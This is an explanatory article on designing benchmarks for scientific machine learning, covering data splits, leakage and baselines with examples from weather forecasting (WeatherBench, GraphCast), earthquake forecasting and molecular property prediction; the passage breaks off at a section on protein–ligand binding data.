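# Benchmark design for scientific machine learning

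## What a benchmark for a learned scientific model consists of

Scientific machine learning uses models fitted to data, rather than written out from theory, to predict how natural systems behave. A benchmark fixes the data, task, error measure, reference methods and rules so that different groups can compare such models. The models differ in their inputs and outputs. A global weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. A binding predictor estimates how tightly a drug molecule attaches to a protein. A learned solver takes the starting condition of a differential equation, such as one describing fluid flow, and returns an approximate solution in place of a conventional numerical code.

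Without a benchmark, papers about such models are hard to compare. Suppose two groups each report the most accurate five-day temperature forecast. One group tested on 2018, on a coarse grid, and averaged the absolute errors; the other tested on 2020, on a fine grid, and averaged the squared errors. Nobody can tell from the two numbers which model is better. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) built *WeatherBench* because the first studies of learned weather forecasting looked promising but had no dataset or error measure in common.

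Most learned weather models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations, including some made after the moment described. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly values of temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities for the whole globe on a quarter-degree grid.

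Using the same archive does not by itself make results comparable. Two recent papers both used ERA5 data from *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the successor to the 2020 benchmark. For its global forecasts, *OneForecast* (2025) used a 1.5-degree grid of about 29,000 points, trained on 1959 to 2017, chose settings on 2018 and 2019, and tested on 2020. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) used a quarter-degree grid of about a million points, trained on 1979 to 2020, and validated on 2021. Each set-up is internally consistent, and the second keeps variables, grid and years constant across all the models it compares. But the second paper's training data include all of 2020, the year on which *OneForecast* was tested, so even rerunning its models on that year would not settle which paper has the better model.

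### Training, validation and test data

Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to known answers. A flexible model can achieve this by learning quirks of the particular examples, including noise, and then do badly on new ones. Because of this problem, called overfitting, builders divide the data. They fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as the model's size or when to stop training, and keep a test set for the final score.

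A benchmark needs a validation set as well as training and test sets, because choosing settings by their test scores makes those scores unreliable. *Dataset splitting*, a teaching page from the University of Cambridge, gives an example with 1,000 labelled items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68% of the test items right, and a student's own method gets 64%. The student then notices a setting that could be changed. The gap is only four items, so a few rounds of changing settings and rechecking the same 100 items could close it by luck. With a separate validation set, the student can try as many settings as they like and still use the test items for a fair measure of the final method.

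The logic is easier to see in symbols. Write $f$ for the model, $n$ for the number of test cases, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the input and the true answer of case $i$, and $L$ for the error measure. The benchmark score is the average error on the test set:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{L(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

A reader usually wants to know the expected error, $\mathbb{E}[L(f(X), Y)]$, the average over all cases $(X, Y)$ of the same kind that the model could be applied to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the score is a sound estimate of this error. The test data must be independent of the model, the test cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

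Leakage breaks the first condition by letting information about the test set reach the model or its builders, which inflates the score. In the simplest case, the same record appears in both the training and test sets. Leakage is harder to spot when a builder uses all the data to choose the input variables before splitting it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reviews of leakage from many fields; one, in clinical epidemiology, found it in 48 of 71 papers.

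### The parts and what each one settles

Besides a split, a benchmark has a metric, a baseline and a leaderboard. A metric turns predictions and true values into a number. A common one is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between them. A baseline is a reference method used to measure what a new model adds. In weather forecasting, the simplest baseline is climatology, the historical average for the place and time of year. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks entries by score. The table below shows all the parts of an invented but typical benchmark.

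| Part | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What does the model receive, and what must it predict? | From the state of the atmosphere now, the temperature two metres above the ground in five days |
| Data | What do models learn from, and what counts as the right answer? | ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid |
| Split | Which data may shape the model, and which only score it? | Train on 1959–2017, validate on 2018–2019, test on 2020 |
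| Metric | Which errors count, and how heavily? | RMSE over the globe |
| Baselines | What score would existing methods get? | Climatology and a physical forecast |
| Rules | What may entrants use, and who works out the score? | Nothing from 2020 in training; one public program scores everyone |

Published lists of a benchmark's components differ in a few items. Freiesleben and Zezulka name a learning problem, a split dataset, a metric and a leaderboard, but not baselines. Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025), in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, leave out the leaderboard but require a reference solution, with documentation and code good enough for someone else to reproduce it. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), which gives language models research problems, supplies two reference scores with every task, one from a submission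 that uses no knowledge of the field and one from reproducing a published method. This seems the better practice, because even a reader who has never seen the task can interpret a score between the two.

The task is the easiest part to overlook, because a large public dataset already looks like a benchmark. The statistician David Donoho distinguishes between sharing data, sharing code and posing a challenge problem in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). With shared data and code but no challenge problem, researchers can explore the data and rerun one another's analyses, but they have no agreed problem on which to improve.

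Hawks and colleagues also provide a way to check the list against existing benchmarks. Working within MLCommons, a consortium that runs computing benchmarks, they rate scientific benchmarks from 0 to 5 in six categories: software environment, problem specification, dataset, metrics, reference solution and documentation. An average of at least 4.5 earns an endorsement. ClimateLearn, a set of weather and climate tasks built on ERA5, scores 5.00. PDEBench, for learned solvers of differential equations, scores 4.50, and The Well, a collection of physics simulations, scores 4.00. The Materials Project, a heavily used database of crystal properties, scores 1.92. Its low score probably reflects Donoho's distinction more than any fault in the data, since Hawks and colleagues complain that many supposed benchmarks are datasets without a concrete task.

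The rubric gives four of the five dataset points to findability, accessibility, interoperability and reusability, and one to having a well-defined split. The split is therefore worth 1 point in 30, and a benchmark with no split and full marks elsewhere would average 4.83 and still receive the endorsement. No points depend on a check for leakage. The five points for the reference solution depend on whether it is public, documented and complete, so a weak baseline can earn them all. The rubric also doesn't cover whether any room for improvement remains, which *Automating ML for Science* (2026) makes a condition for admitting a benchmark to its collection. (On MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87%, so further gains mean little.) A high rating is therefore good evidence that an outsider could run the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that the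 resulting score can be trusted.

### Where the common task framework came from

The practice of competing on shared data grew out of American research on speech and translation. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed machine translation for the US government and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit". Funding for machine translation collapsed, and funding for speech recognition fell in a similar way. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, it made the money conditional on regular, objective tests.

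Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, set out the rules for the first of these. This first round already had most of the problems of later benchmarks. Texas Instruments had recorded volunteers reading sentences from a limited vocabulary, and the organisers set aside about half of the recordings for training. The entrants were Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN. Each test used 100 sentences, down from a planned 1,200, partly because of the processing time. Pallett, at the National Bureau of Standards, barred entrants from tuning their systems through repeated runs on the test sentences. But he allowed many exceptions for demonstrating different grammars and algorithms, and conceded that such use "constitutes training on test material". Some of the grammars had also been fitted to a pool of sentences that included the test sentences,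 and each site scored its own output with its own software.

Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes the "common task framework", a name it takes from the linguist Mark Liberman, as having three ingredients: a public training dataset with measurements and a correct label for each case, enrolled competitors who all try to infer a rule for predicting the label, and a neutral referee who runs each submitted rule on hidden test data and reports the score. Liberman summarized the experience with this framework by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data.

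Donoho goes further, claiming that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. The association is real, but it does not show which caused which. Speech, translation and image recognition also had plentiful data and answers that any competent person could check, and both would have helped even without the framework. The best scientific example in Donoho's favour is protein structure prediction, which has had a common challenge, CASP, since 1994. The models behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry proved themselves there. Adoption has been slow elsewhere in the natural sciences, as Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*.

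In practice, much of machine learning did away with the referee and published its test sets online. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that this worked, at least for ranking models, even though it should not have. The standard evidence comes from ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt concludes that model rankings are the main result that carries over from such benchmarks.

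### What is different about scientific data

Scientists often need more than a ranking of models. A grid operator planning for tomorrow's wind, for example, has to know how large the forecast error is likely to be, not just which model's error is smaller. The absolute score therefore matters more than it does in benchmarks built on photographs, and the conditions that make it trustworthy are harder to meet.

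The first difficulty is keeping the test set independent of the training data. The atmosphere at noon looks much like the atmosphere at six in the morning, so a random split of ERA5 would put near-copies of the test cases into the training set. WeatherBench therefore splits the data by time. A similar problem arises with molecules that chemists made as small variations on one another. Language benchmarks have a different problem because the models train on so much of the internet that, as Hardt notes, evaluators do not know what a model was trained on. A scientific model usually has a named training archive, so its builders can list every record in it, but they cannot tell from the list how much information those records contain about the test set.

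Correlation also reduces the effective size of the test set. One year of six-hourly fields on the 1.5-degree grid contains about 42 million values for a single variable, but neighbouring values are mostly redundant, and the year includes only one Atlantic hurricane season. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider a year enough for robust estimates in WeatherBench. That is plausible for the average error over the globe but much less so for rare storms, where a second year might well change the ranking of models with close scores.

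A benchmark also needs reference answers, and in science these are often estimates. ERA5's temperature for an empty stretch of ocean in 1985 is an estimate that nobody can go back and check by measurement. ImageNet has mistakes too (by one estimate about a fifth of its images could carry more than one label), but a person can look at the photograph again. ERA5 is better where instruments are dense and possibly biased for quantities such as rainfall, and a model both trained on it and scored against it gains by reproducing its errors. Occasionally such errors are found with the help of a learned model. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports one found using GraphCast, a learned weather model. In chemistry, the reference energies in many benchmarks come from approximate quantum calculations, and for learned solvers the reference is generally the output of a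 conventional solver, which has its own numerical error.

Finally, many sciences already have methods that work. A learned weather model has to beat physical forecasting systems that national centres have refined for decades, whereas a new image classifier had mainly other classifiers to beat. The 2020 WeatherBench therefore published scores for purely physical models as well as for linear regression and deep learning. GraphCast drew attention because it was the first learned model to beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast on several of the benchmark's main measures. Theory also provides tests that the leaderboard lacks. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the forecast, which is known as the butterfly effect. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work in which learned models with excellent WeatherBench scores failed to reproduce this effect.

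## Fixed training, validation and test periods

A random split can inflate a score when neighbouring days are alike. A small invented series shows by how much, and is simple enough to calculate every error exactly.

### A worked example of a random split

Take a daily temperature series. Write each value as its distance from the average for the time of year, scaled so that the standard deviation is 1. Each day keeps 0.8 of the previous day's value and adds fresh random noise:

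$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the overall variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, and days $k$ apart have a correlation of $0.8^k$.

If a benchmark builder randomly assigns 80% of the days to training and 20% to testing, each neighbour of a test day has a 20% chance of also being a test day. Both neighbours are test days in only 4% of cases. The other 96% of test days have at least one adjacent training day, and 64% have two.

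A lookup table can exploit this. The best guess from one neighbour is 0.8 times its value, which has an error variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and a typical error of 0.6. The best guess from both neighbours is 0.8/(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 0.49 times their sum, which reduces the typical error to √(0.36/1.64) ≈ 0.47. Climatology, which always guesses zero, has a typical error of 1.0.

| Method | Typical error, in standard deviations |
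|---|---|
| Climatology | 1.00 |
| Best possible forecast, five days ahead | 0.94 |
| Best possible forecast, one day ahead | 0.60 |
| Copying from one neighbour | 0.60 |
| Copying from both neighbours | 0.47 |

Suppose the builder tests a five-day forecast by giving the model day 10 and having it predict day 15. The training set probably pairs day 9 with day 14 and day 11 with day 16. Days 9 and 11 look much like day 10, so a flexible model that has memorised both pairs can blend days 14 and 16 and reach an error near 0.47. That is half the error of the best possible five-day forecast, but the model has learned nothing about forecasting. In real use, days 14 and 16 have not happened yet, so the model cannot blend them.

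Splitting by time removes nearly all of this advantage. If the test set is the final year, only its first day has a neighbour in the training set, and a real forecaster could also have used that neighbour because it is in the past.

A gap between the blocks removes most of the remaining overlap and correlation between them. A five-day forecast started on 29 December has its input in one year and its target in the next, and a gap as long as the lead time removes such cases. A longer gap also reduces the correlation, which in the example falls to 0.11 after ten days and 0.01 after twenty. This matters most when training data come after the block used for scoring, as they do around a validation year in the middle of an archive, because the model can then use information from the future. In real data, ocean temperatures and soil moisture change over months, so a gap of a few days cannot remove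 all dependence between the blocks.

### The dates in WeatherBench

The data that Rasp and colleagues released in 2020 run from 1979 to 2018, with 2017 and 2018 as the test period. Models may train on values up to 23:00 on 31 December 2016. Test forecasts start from 00:00 on 1 January 2017, so scoring begins one lead time later, which is 4 January for a three-day forecast. Without that delay, a three-day forecast for 1 January would start from 29 December, which is in the training set.

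This leaves a single hour between the last training field and the first test input. The short gap probably does little harm here, because all the training data come before the test data and only a few days out of two years lie close to the boundary.

Rasp and colleagues used 2016 for validation, but they let entrants choose any period up to the end of that year. They advised using a long continuous period rather than a random selection because the data are correlated in time. They estimated that forty years of hourly fields make about 350,000 samples, but only about 15,000 are distinct if the weather situation changes about once a day. A random split of the hourly fields would put samples from almost every one of those situations in both the training and validation sets.

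Clare, Jamil and Morcrette (2021) worked within these dates in *Combining Distribution-Based Neural Networks to Predict Weather Forecast Probabilities*. They used 2015 to decide when to stop training each network and 2016 to compare network designs. The second validation year helps because a network stopped when it scored best on 2015 will look slightly too good on that year. They kept the 2017–2018 scores out of their design decisions, but they did run preliminary networks on those years. They report finding the same results as on 2016, and left the figures out to avoid misleading readers. When a test set is public, only the entrants' own discipline prevents early test results from influencing the design.

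*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter procedure, with separate development and test phases. During development, the researchers trained on data from 1979–2015 and validated on 2016–2017, and neither they nor the training software had access to later data. They then froze the design and every training choice, and trained four new versions on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, scoring each only on later years. The training data for these final versions included the validation years, which is legitimate once the choices are frozen and avoids wasting two recent years of data.

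### Numbers computed before training

Leakage can also enter through quantities that builders compute in advance. Most networks need inputs on a common scale, so builders subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the data used to compute these normalising constants include the test years, the constants carry a little information about those years, such as how warm they were. Lam and colleagues computed theirs from 1979–2015 data. Including one test year among forty would probably have a tiny effect, but leaving it out takes no extra work.

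The same rule applies to climatology. If the climatology is a plain average over $N$ years, and the years vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/N)$ for a test year outside the average. Including the test year pulls the average towards that year's value and reduces the expected squared error to $\sigma^2(1 - 1/N)$. With 30 years, this lowers the root-mean-square error by about 3%. The baseline then looks better than it is, which puts a new model at a disadvantage. The difference can matter at long lead times, where good forecasts are only slightly better than climatology.

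Both WeatherBench versions compute their climate averages only from years before their main test periods. The original *WeatherBench* uses 1979–2016, and *WeatherBench 2* uses 1990–2019 for a 2020 test. Because the climate is warming, however, these averages are out of date by the test period. The 1990–2019 average describes the climate of about 2005, and *WeatherBench 2* does not correct for the drift, which is strongest for temperature.

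### Why WeatherBench 2 uses 2020

*WeatherBench 2* gives two reasons for testing on 2020. The year was recent but left several later years free for independent tests, and forecasts for it were already available from many of the learned models to be compared. The second reason matters in practice because a benchmark without existing entries offers few results to compare a new model against.

A single year could still be unrepresentative, so the paper also reports scores for 2018. Absolute errors are hard to compare between the two years, because some years are harder to forecast than others and ECMWF upgrades its physical model about once or twice a year. The relative differences between models are a more useful check, and these changed little between the years. This is good evidence for the broad comparison of average errors, but not for how the models compare on rare storms.

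The test covers forecasts started at 00:00 and 12:00 on every day of 2020, so those started in late December run into 2021. At a ten-day lead time, this affects 20 of the 732 forecasts, and leaving them out made a negligible difference to the scores. They would matter more for a model trained on data from 2021.

### One test year, several training periods

Fixing the test year does not determine what data a model may be trained on. The models scored on 2020 have quite different training histories, according to *WeatherBench 2*, Google Research's *FAQ* for the benchmark's website, and the models' own papers.

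| Model | Training years | Use of the other years |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | 2019 for validation; 2018, 2020 and 2021 for testing |
| GraphCast, version scored on 2020 | 1979–2019 | 2020 for testing |
| Keisler's graph network | 1979–2020, except six years | 1991, 2004 and 2017 for validation; 2012, 2016 and 2020 for testing |
| *OneForecast* | 1959–2017 | 2018–2019 for validation; 2020 for testing |
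| WeatherMesh 4 | 1971–2019 and 2021–2023 | 2020 for testing |

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both use a quarter-degree grid, but for the 2020 test, GraphCast's training data extends two years later than Pangu-Weather's. A gap between their scores therefore reflects differences in both model design and training data.

Ryan Keisler, who built one of the first competitive learned weather models, spread the validation and test years through the archive. Because he held out whole years, only the days around each New Year are close in time to training data. This causes no problem for 2020, since every training year is earlier. A score on 2012 would be harder to interpret, because the model had trained on data from 2013, 2014 and 2015 that a forecaster in 2012 could not have had.

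WeatherMesh 4, from the company WindBorne, has this problem on the benchmark's main test year. Its training data resume in January 2021, so they include the weather that some of its late-December forecasts are scored against. The direct effect on a yearly average is probably small, for the reason given above. But the model has also learned from three years of later climate, so its score is not a fair estimate of how it would have done in 2020. Google Research lists the training years beside the model's name, so readers can at least discount the result.

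Lam and colleagues tested whether more recent training data improves forecasts by scoring all four versions of GraphCast on 2021. The version trained through 2020 predicted the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather about 5.5 km up, more accurately than the version trained through 2017. The older version was still competitive with ECMWF's physical forecast. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), an archive of GraphCast forecasts for 1979–2024, reports an effect in the same direction and warns users that a model can become stale.

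The newer versions also had more data in total, which might explain the gain. This is less likely because Lam and colleagues found little benefit in preliminary work from adding the twenty years from 1959 to 1978. Three recent years therefore seem to help more than twenty old ones, either because the climate has changed or because the older reanalysis is based on fewer observations.

More recent training data does not explain all of GraphCast's lead over Pangu-Weather. Lam and colleagues compared the two on their main test year, 2018, using versions of both models trained on data from 1979–2017. GraphCast was more accurate on 99.2% of 252 combinations of variable, level and lead time.

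Another way to even out the training years is to retrain the competing models. *OneForecast* did this for its main comparison, training four earlier designs within the same framework and settings as its own. This removes the difference in data, but the retrained models may be weaker than the versions their developers tuned. A test can also easily include data from outside the test period. One of the two tropical cyclones that *OneForecast* uses to show its model's skill on extremes, Typhoon Yagi, dates from 2018, a validation year.

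### Leakage in an earthquake benchmark

In earthquake forecasting, researchers replaced a faulty split and measured how far the scores fell. The models, called neural point processes, use a neural network to estimate how likely an earthquake is at each time and place, given the earthquakes so far. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) examined the benchmark that machine-learning groups had been using for these models. Chen and colleagues had introduced that benchmark in 2021 with data on Japan from 1990 to 2020.

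Chen and colleagues had split the record into month-long segments and assigned them to training, validation and testing in an alternating pattern. Large earthquakes trigger others nearby for weeks or months, so when one strikes during a test month, its aftershocks can continue into the training month that follows. A model fitted to those aftershocks already predicts activity in that area when it is tested. This is the two-neighbour case from the worked example, with months instead of days.

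They had also removed November 2010 to December 2011, calling the sequences in it "too long" and "outliers". That period contains the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan. Stockman and colleagues point out that large earthquakes and their aftershocks are the most important to forecast.

To measure the inflation, Stockman and colleagues restored the missing months and split the data chronologically, with training from 1992, validation from 2007 and testing from 2011 to 2020. They scored three neural models by information gain, which is the logarithm of the probability density a model assigned to each earthquake minus the logarithm of the density a baseline assigned to it, averaged over all earthquakes. The baseline was a Poisson process with the same constant rate everywhere.

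| Neural model | Gain with alternating segments, Tohoku removed | Gain with a split by time, Tohoku included |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSTPP | 12.16 | 2.76 |
| DeepSTPP | 11.77 | 2.95 |
| NSTPP | 11.26 | 1.99 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the drop is larger than it looks. A gain of 2 means the model typically gave the observed earthquakes about seven times the density that the baseline did, while a gain of 11 means about 60,000 times. The top two models also switched places, though the gap between them is small.

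Leakage explains only part of the fall. The new test also includes Tohoku, which is hard to forecast. In addition, the catalogue changed in 2009, when the US Geological Survey stopped recording earthquakes below magnitude 4.0 in its global data. With alternating segments, training and test data both included records from before and after this change, but the split by time meant that models were trained on records that included small earthquakes and tested on records without them. The comparison therefore shows that the old scores were far too high as a guide to forecasting, but not how much each cause contributed to the fall. Stockman and colleagues advise against using the Japanese dataset, even in its corrected form.

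### The corrected benchmark and the ETAS model

The replacement uses several catalogues from California, all split by time. The largest region, the whole state, has a warm-up period from 1971, training from 1981, validation from 1998 and testing from 2007 to January 2020. The warm-up period supplies the earlier earthquakes that a model needs as input at the start of training. During testing, a model may also receive all the earthquakes before the moment it is forecasting. This is not leakage, because a forecaster would have that data too, and the split restricts only the data used for fitting.

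The new benchmark also includes a serious competitor. ETAS, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, dates from 1988 and is in official use in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. It gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ and place $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\lambda(t, \mathbf{x}) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} g\big(t - t_i,\ \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2,\ m_i\big)$$

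Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate. The sum runs over all past earthquakes, each with time $t_i$, place $\mathbf{x}_i$ and magnitude $m_i$. The function $g$ decreases with time and distance and increases steeply with magnitude. Papers using the old benchmark had not compared their neural models with a model of this kind that covered both time and place.

None of the five neural models that Stockman and colleagues tested beat ETAS overall. The three that could be scored by likelihood came close to ETAS on the timing of earthquakes and in some cases did slightly better, but ETAS was better on location on every Californian dataset.

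The other two, SMASH and DSTPP, produce simulated sequences instead of probabilities, so they went through tests from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group that runs forecasting experiments. Each model simulated every test day 10,000 times and passed a day if the real earthquakes fell within the range of its simulations. A perfectly calibrated model would pass about 95% of days. For the number of earthquakes across California, ETAS passed 95.8% of days, DSTPP 86.7% and SMASH 86.2%. For their locations in the southern Californian catalogue, ETAS passed 88.3%, SMASH 51.1% and DSTPP 6.1%.

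The neural models that gave likelihoods fell furthest behind ETAS during the largest sequences, such as those after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019. They did relatively well in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS assumes it is constant. Removing Tohoku from the old benchmark had therefore excluded the kind of event on which these models are weakest.

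One can reasonably object to the comparison because ETAS uses magnitudes and the five neural models, as implemented, do not. Two of them also look back at only the last 20 earthquakes. The result therefore applies to these particular models, not to neural networks in general. Two earlier neural models, which forecast timing but not location, had moderately beaten a version of ETAS that also forecast only timing. ETAS also seemed to have an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the training and validation periods combined, but refitting it to the training period alone left its scores effectively unchanged.

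### Test years age

Even a well-chosen test period becomes less useful as developers train models on newer data. The original WeatherBench test years were 2017 and 2018. By 2022, Pangu-Weather had been trained on data through 2017, and GraphCast's developers had used 2017 for validation. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 data had been trained on both of the original test years, so its score on the old benchmark would be a poor measure of how well it forecasts unseen weather.

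The same is now happening to 2020. The models in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* were trained on it, whereas WeatherMesh 4 was trained on the years on either side. Developers have good reason to use every recent year if they want the best forecast for tomorrow, but they have to leave one out to get a valid benchmark score.

Retraining for each test year avoids the conflict. According to Google Research, Google DeepMind did this for GenCast, a later model that produces many possible forecasts at once, training a separate version for each test year on data up to the year before. The score then describes a training method rather than one fixed model, which is arguably what a forecasting centre needs if it plans to retrain every year. But training GraphCast once took about four weeks on 32 specialised processors, and smaller groups may not be able to repeat that for every test year.

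The alternative is to move the test period forward. *WeatherBench 2* allows for a later or longer period, and RealBench, a newer weather benchmark, tests on 2025. Scores from different test years are not comparable, because one year may be easier to forecast than another. The organisers therefore have to run the older models again, which requires their code and trained weights. Older models are also at a growing disadvantage unrelated to their design, because their training data is further from the test period. The original Pangu-Weather's training data ended more than seven years before a 2025 test, compared with perhaps one year for a new entrant. A ranking that includes both old and new models needs to list each model's last training year beside its score, and a test year that many entrants have trained on should no longer count towards the ranking.

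## Splits for molecules, proteins and materials that resemble one another

Chemical datasets are redundant in much the same way as weather records, although molecules have no natural order in time. A chemist who finds a promising molecule usually makes dozens of variants, each with one small group of atoms changed, and most behave much like the original. If some variants are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by reusing the answer for the most similar training molecule. Proteins raise the same problem because evolution has copied and altered them into families with similar shapes. Crystals do too, because researchers find many new candidates by swapping one element for a similar one in a known structure. Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, draws its test set from such swaps.

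Splitting these data sensibly requires a measure of resemblance. For small molecules, the usual one starts from a fingerprint, which is a list of the structural fragments a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of molecules $A$ and $B$ is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$T(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If $A$ has 40 fragments, $B$ has 45 and they share 34, the similarity is 34/(40 + 45 − 34) ≈ 0.67. The similarity ranges from 0 for fingerprints with nothing in common to 1 for identical fingerprints.

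### Six molecules and four splits

The set below has three pairs of similar molecules. Salicylic acid is aspirin without its acetyl group, and theophylline is caffeine without one methyl group. Pyroxamide has a nitrogen atom where the cancer drug vorinostat has a carbon. The molecules are real, but the years are invented.

| Molecule | Close relative | Ring structure | Year measured |
|---|---|---|---|
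| Aspirin | Salicylic acid | Benzene | 2012 |
| Salicylic acid | Aspirin | Benzene | 2014 |
| Vorinostat | Pyroxamide | Benzene | 2016 |
| Pyroxamide | Vorinostat | Pyridine | 2021 |
| Caffeine | Theophylline | Xanthine | 2013 |
| Theophylline | Caffeine | Xanthine | 2022 |

If six molecules form three pairs of close relatives and a random split puts two of the six in the test set, there are 15 possible test sets. Only three of these consist of a pair of relatives. In the other 12, or 80%, both test molecules have a close relative in the training set.

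A scaffold split reduces each molecule to its scaffold, which is its rings and the chains that link them, and keeps all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) gives the standard procedure. Caffeine and theophylline stay together, as do aspirin and salicylic acid. But the split can separate vorinostat and pyroxamide, which are similar but have different scaffolds, and it has to keep vorinostat with aspirin because they share a scaffold, even though they hardly resemble each other.

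A cluster split, also called a similarity-based split, groups molecules by the similarity of their fingerprints and assigns each group to a single part of the split. A suitable similarity threshold keeps all three pairs together, but a stricter threshold or a different fingerprint could separate them.

A date-cutoff split divides molecules by time, as WeatherBench does with weather data. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) describes this as giving the most realistic estimate of performance in future use. In this dataset, however, a cutoff at the end of 2020 puts pyroxamide and theophylline in the test set and molecules similar to them in the training set.

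| Split | Example of a test set | Close relatives left in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Aspirin, caffeine | Salicylic acid, theophylline |
| Scaffold | Pyroxamide, caffeine, theophylline | Vorinostat |
| Cluster | Vorinostat, pyroxamide | None |
| Date cutoff | Pyroxamide, theophylline | Vorinostat, caffeine |

### How well the scaffold split works

The scaffold split became standard through MoleculeNet, a 2018 collection of molecular benchmarks that recommended it for several datasets. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) made an early argument for it, finding that on private data from Amgen and Novartis, scores under a chronological split were on average closer to scaffold-split scores than to random-split scores.

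Later work has been less favourable to scaffold splits. Landrum (2024), in *The problem(s) with scaffold splits, part 1*, calls them "unfortunately popular". The vorinostat example comes from Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, who used about 33,000 molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on 60 cancer cell lines. The average similarity between each test molecule and its closest training molecule was 0.72 under a random split and still 0.63 under a scaffold split. It fell to 0.42 with Butina clustering, which groups fingerprints directly, and to 0.38 with a method that first uses UMAP to compress the fingerprints to a few dimensions.

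The choice of split also changed which model looked better. For one breast-cancer cell line, Guo and colleagues counted how many of each model's 100 top-ranked molecules were active. Under a random split, the count was 97 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and 94 for GEM, a pretrained neural network. Under the UMAP split, it was 43 for the random forest and 67 for GEM. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) found that methods ranked in nearly the same order under different splits of HIV screening data, but it compared only random and scaffold splits, which differ little by Guo and colleagues' measurements.

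Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, also questioned the UMAP split. On three of eight MoleculeNet datasets, neither scaffold nor UMAP splits made the training and test sets measurably less alike than random splits did. They averaged similarity over every pair of a training and a test molecule, which can miss near-duplicates. If a test molecule has one near-duplicate with similarity 0.9 among 1,000 training molecules, and the rest average 0.1, the near-duplicate raises the test molecule's average similarity by less than 0.001. Nearest-neighbour similarity, which Guo and colleagues computed, is a better guide to leakage.

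Reimer and colleagues also report that only 5 of 34 combinations of dataset and model scored significantly differently under scaffold splits than under random ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they made only five splits of each kind. The smallest possible p-value from their test when comparing five scores with five others is about 0.008, which becomes 0.27 after their correction for 34 comparisons, so a model with one score per split could never show a significant difference. All five significant results came from Chemprop, a deep-learning model, and on one of those datasets it scored better under the scaffold split.

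More usefully, they found that the training and test sets overlapped less when more molecules shared each scaffold on average (rank correlation of −0.88 across the datasets). When nearly every molecule has its own scaffold, a scaffold split is almost a random split. In the polymer dataset that *Trust Beyond Accuracy* examines, for example, 26% of the repeating units contain no ring and so have no scaffold, and 79% of the scaffold groups have a single member.

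The effect of the split also depends on the property being predicted. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), changing from a random to a scaffold split raised a fingerprint model's error by 83% for the energy of dissolving in water, 38% for solubility and 4% for lipophilicity, the tendency to move from water into an oily solvent. Lipophilicity depends mostly on small groups of atoms that recur across scaffolds, which probably explains why unfamiliar scaffolds raised the error so little.

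### Removing near-duplicates from a binding benchmark

Data for predicting how tightly a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein can contain further kinds of resemblance, because complexes can share a similar protein, ligand or way of fitting together. Developers train most models for this task on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and usually report scores on CASF-2016, a standard test set of 285 complexes.

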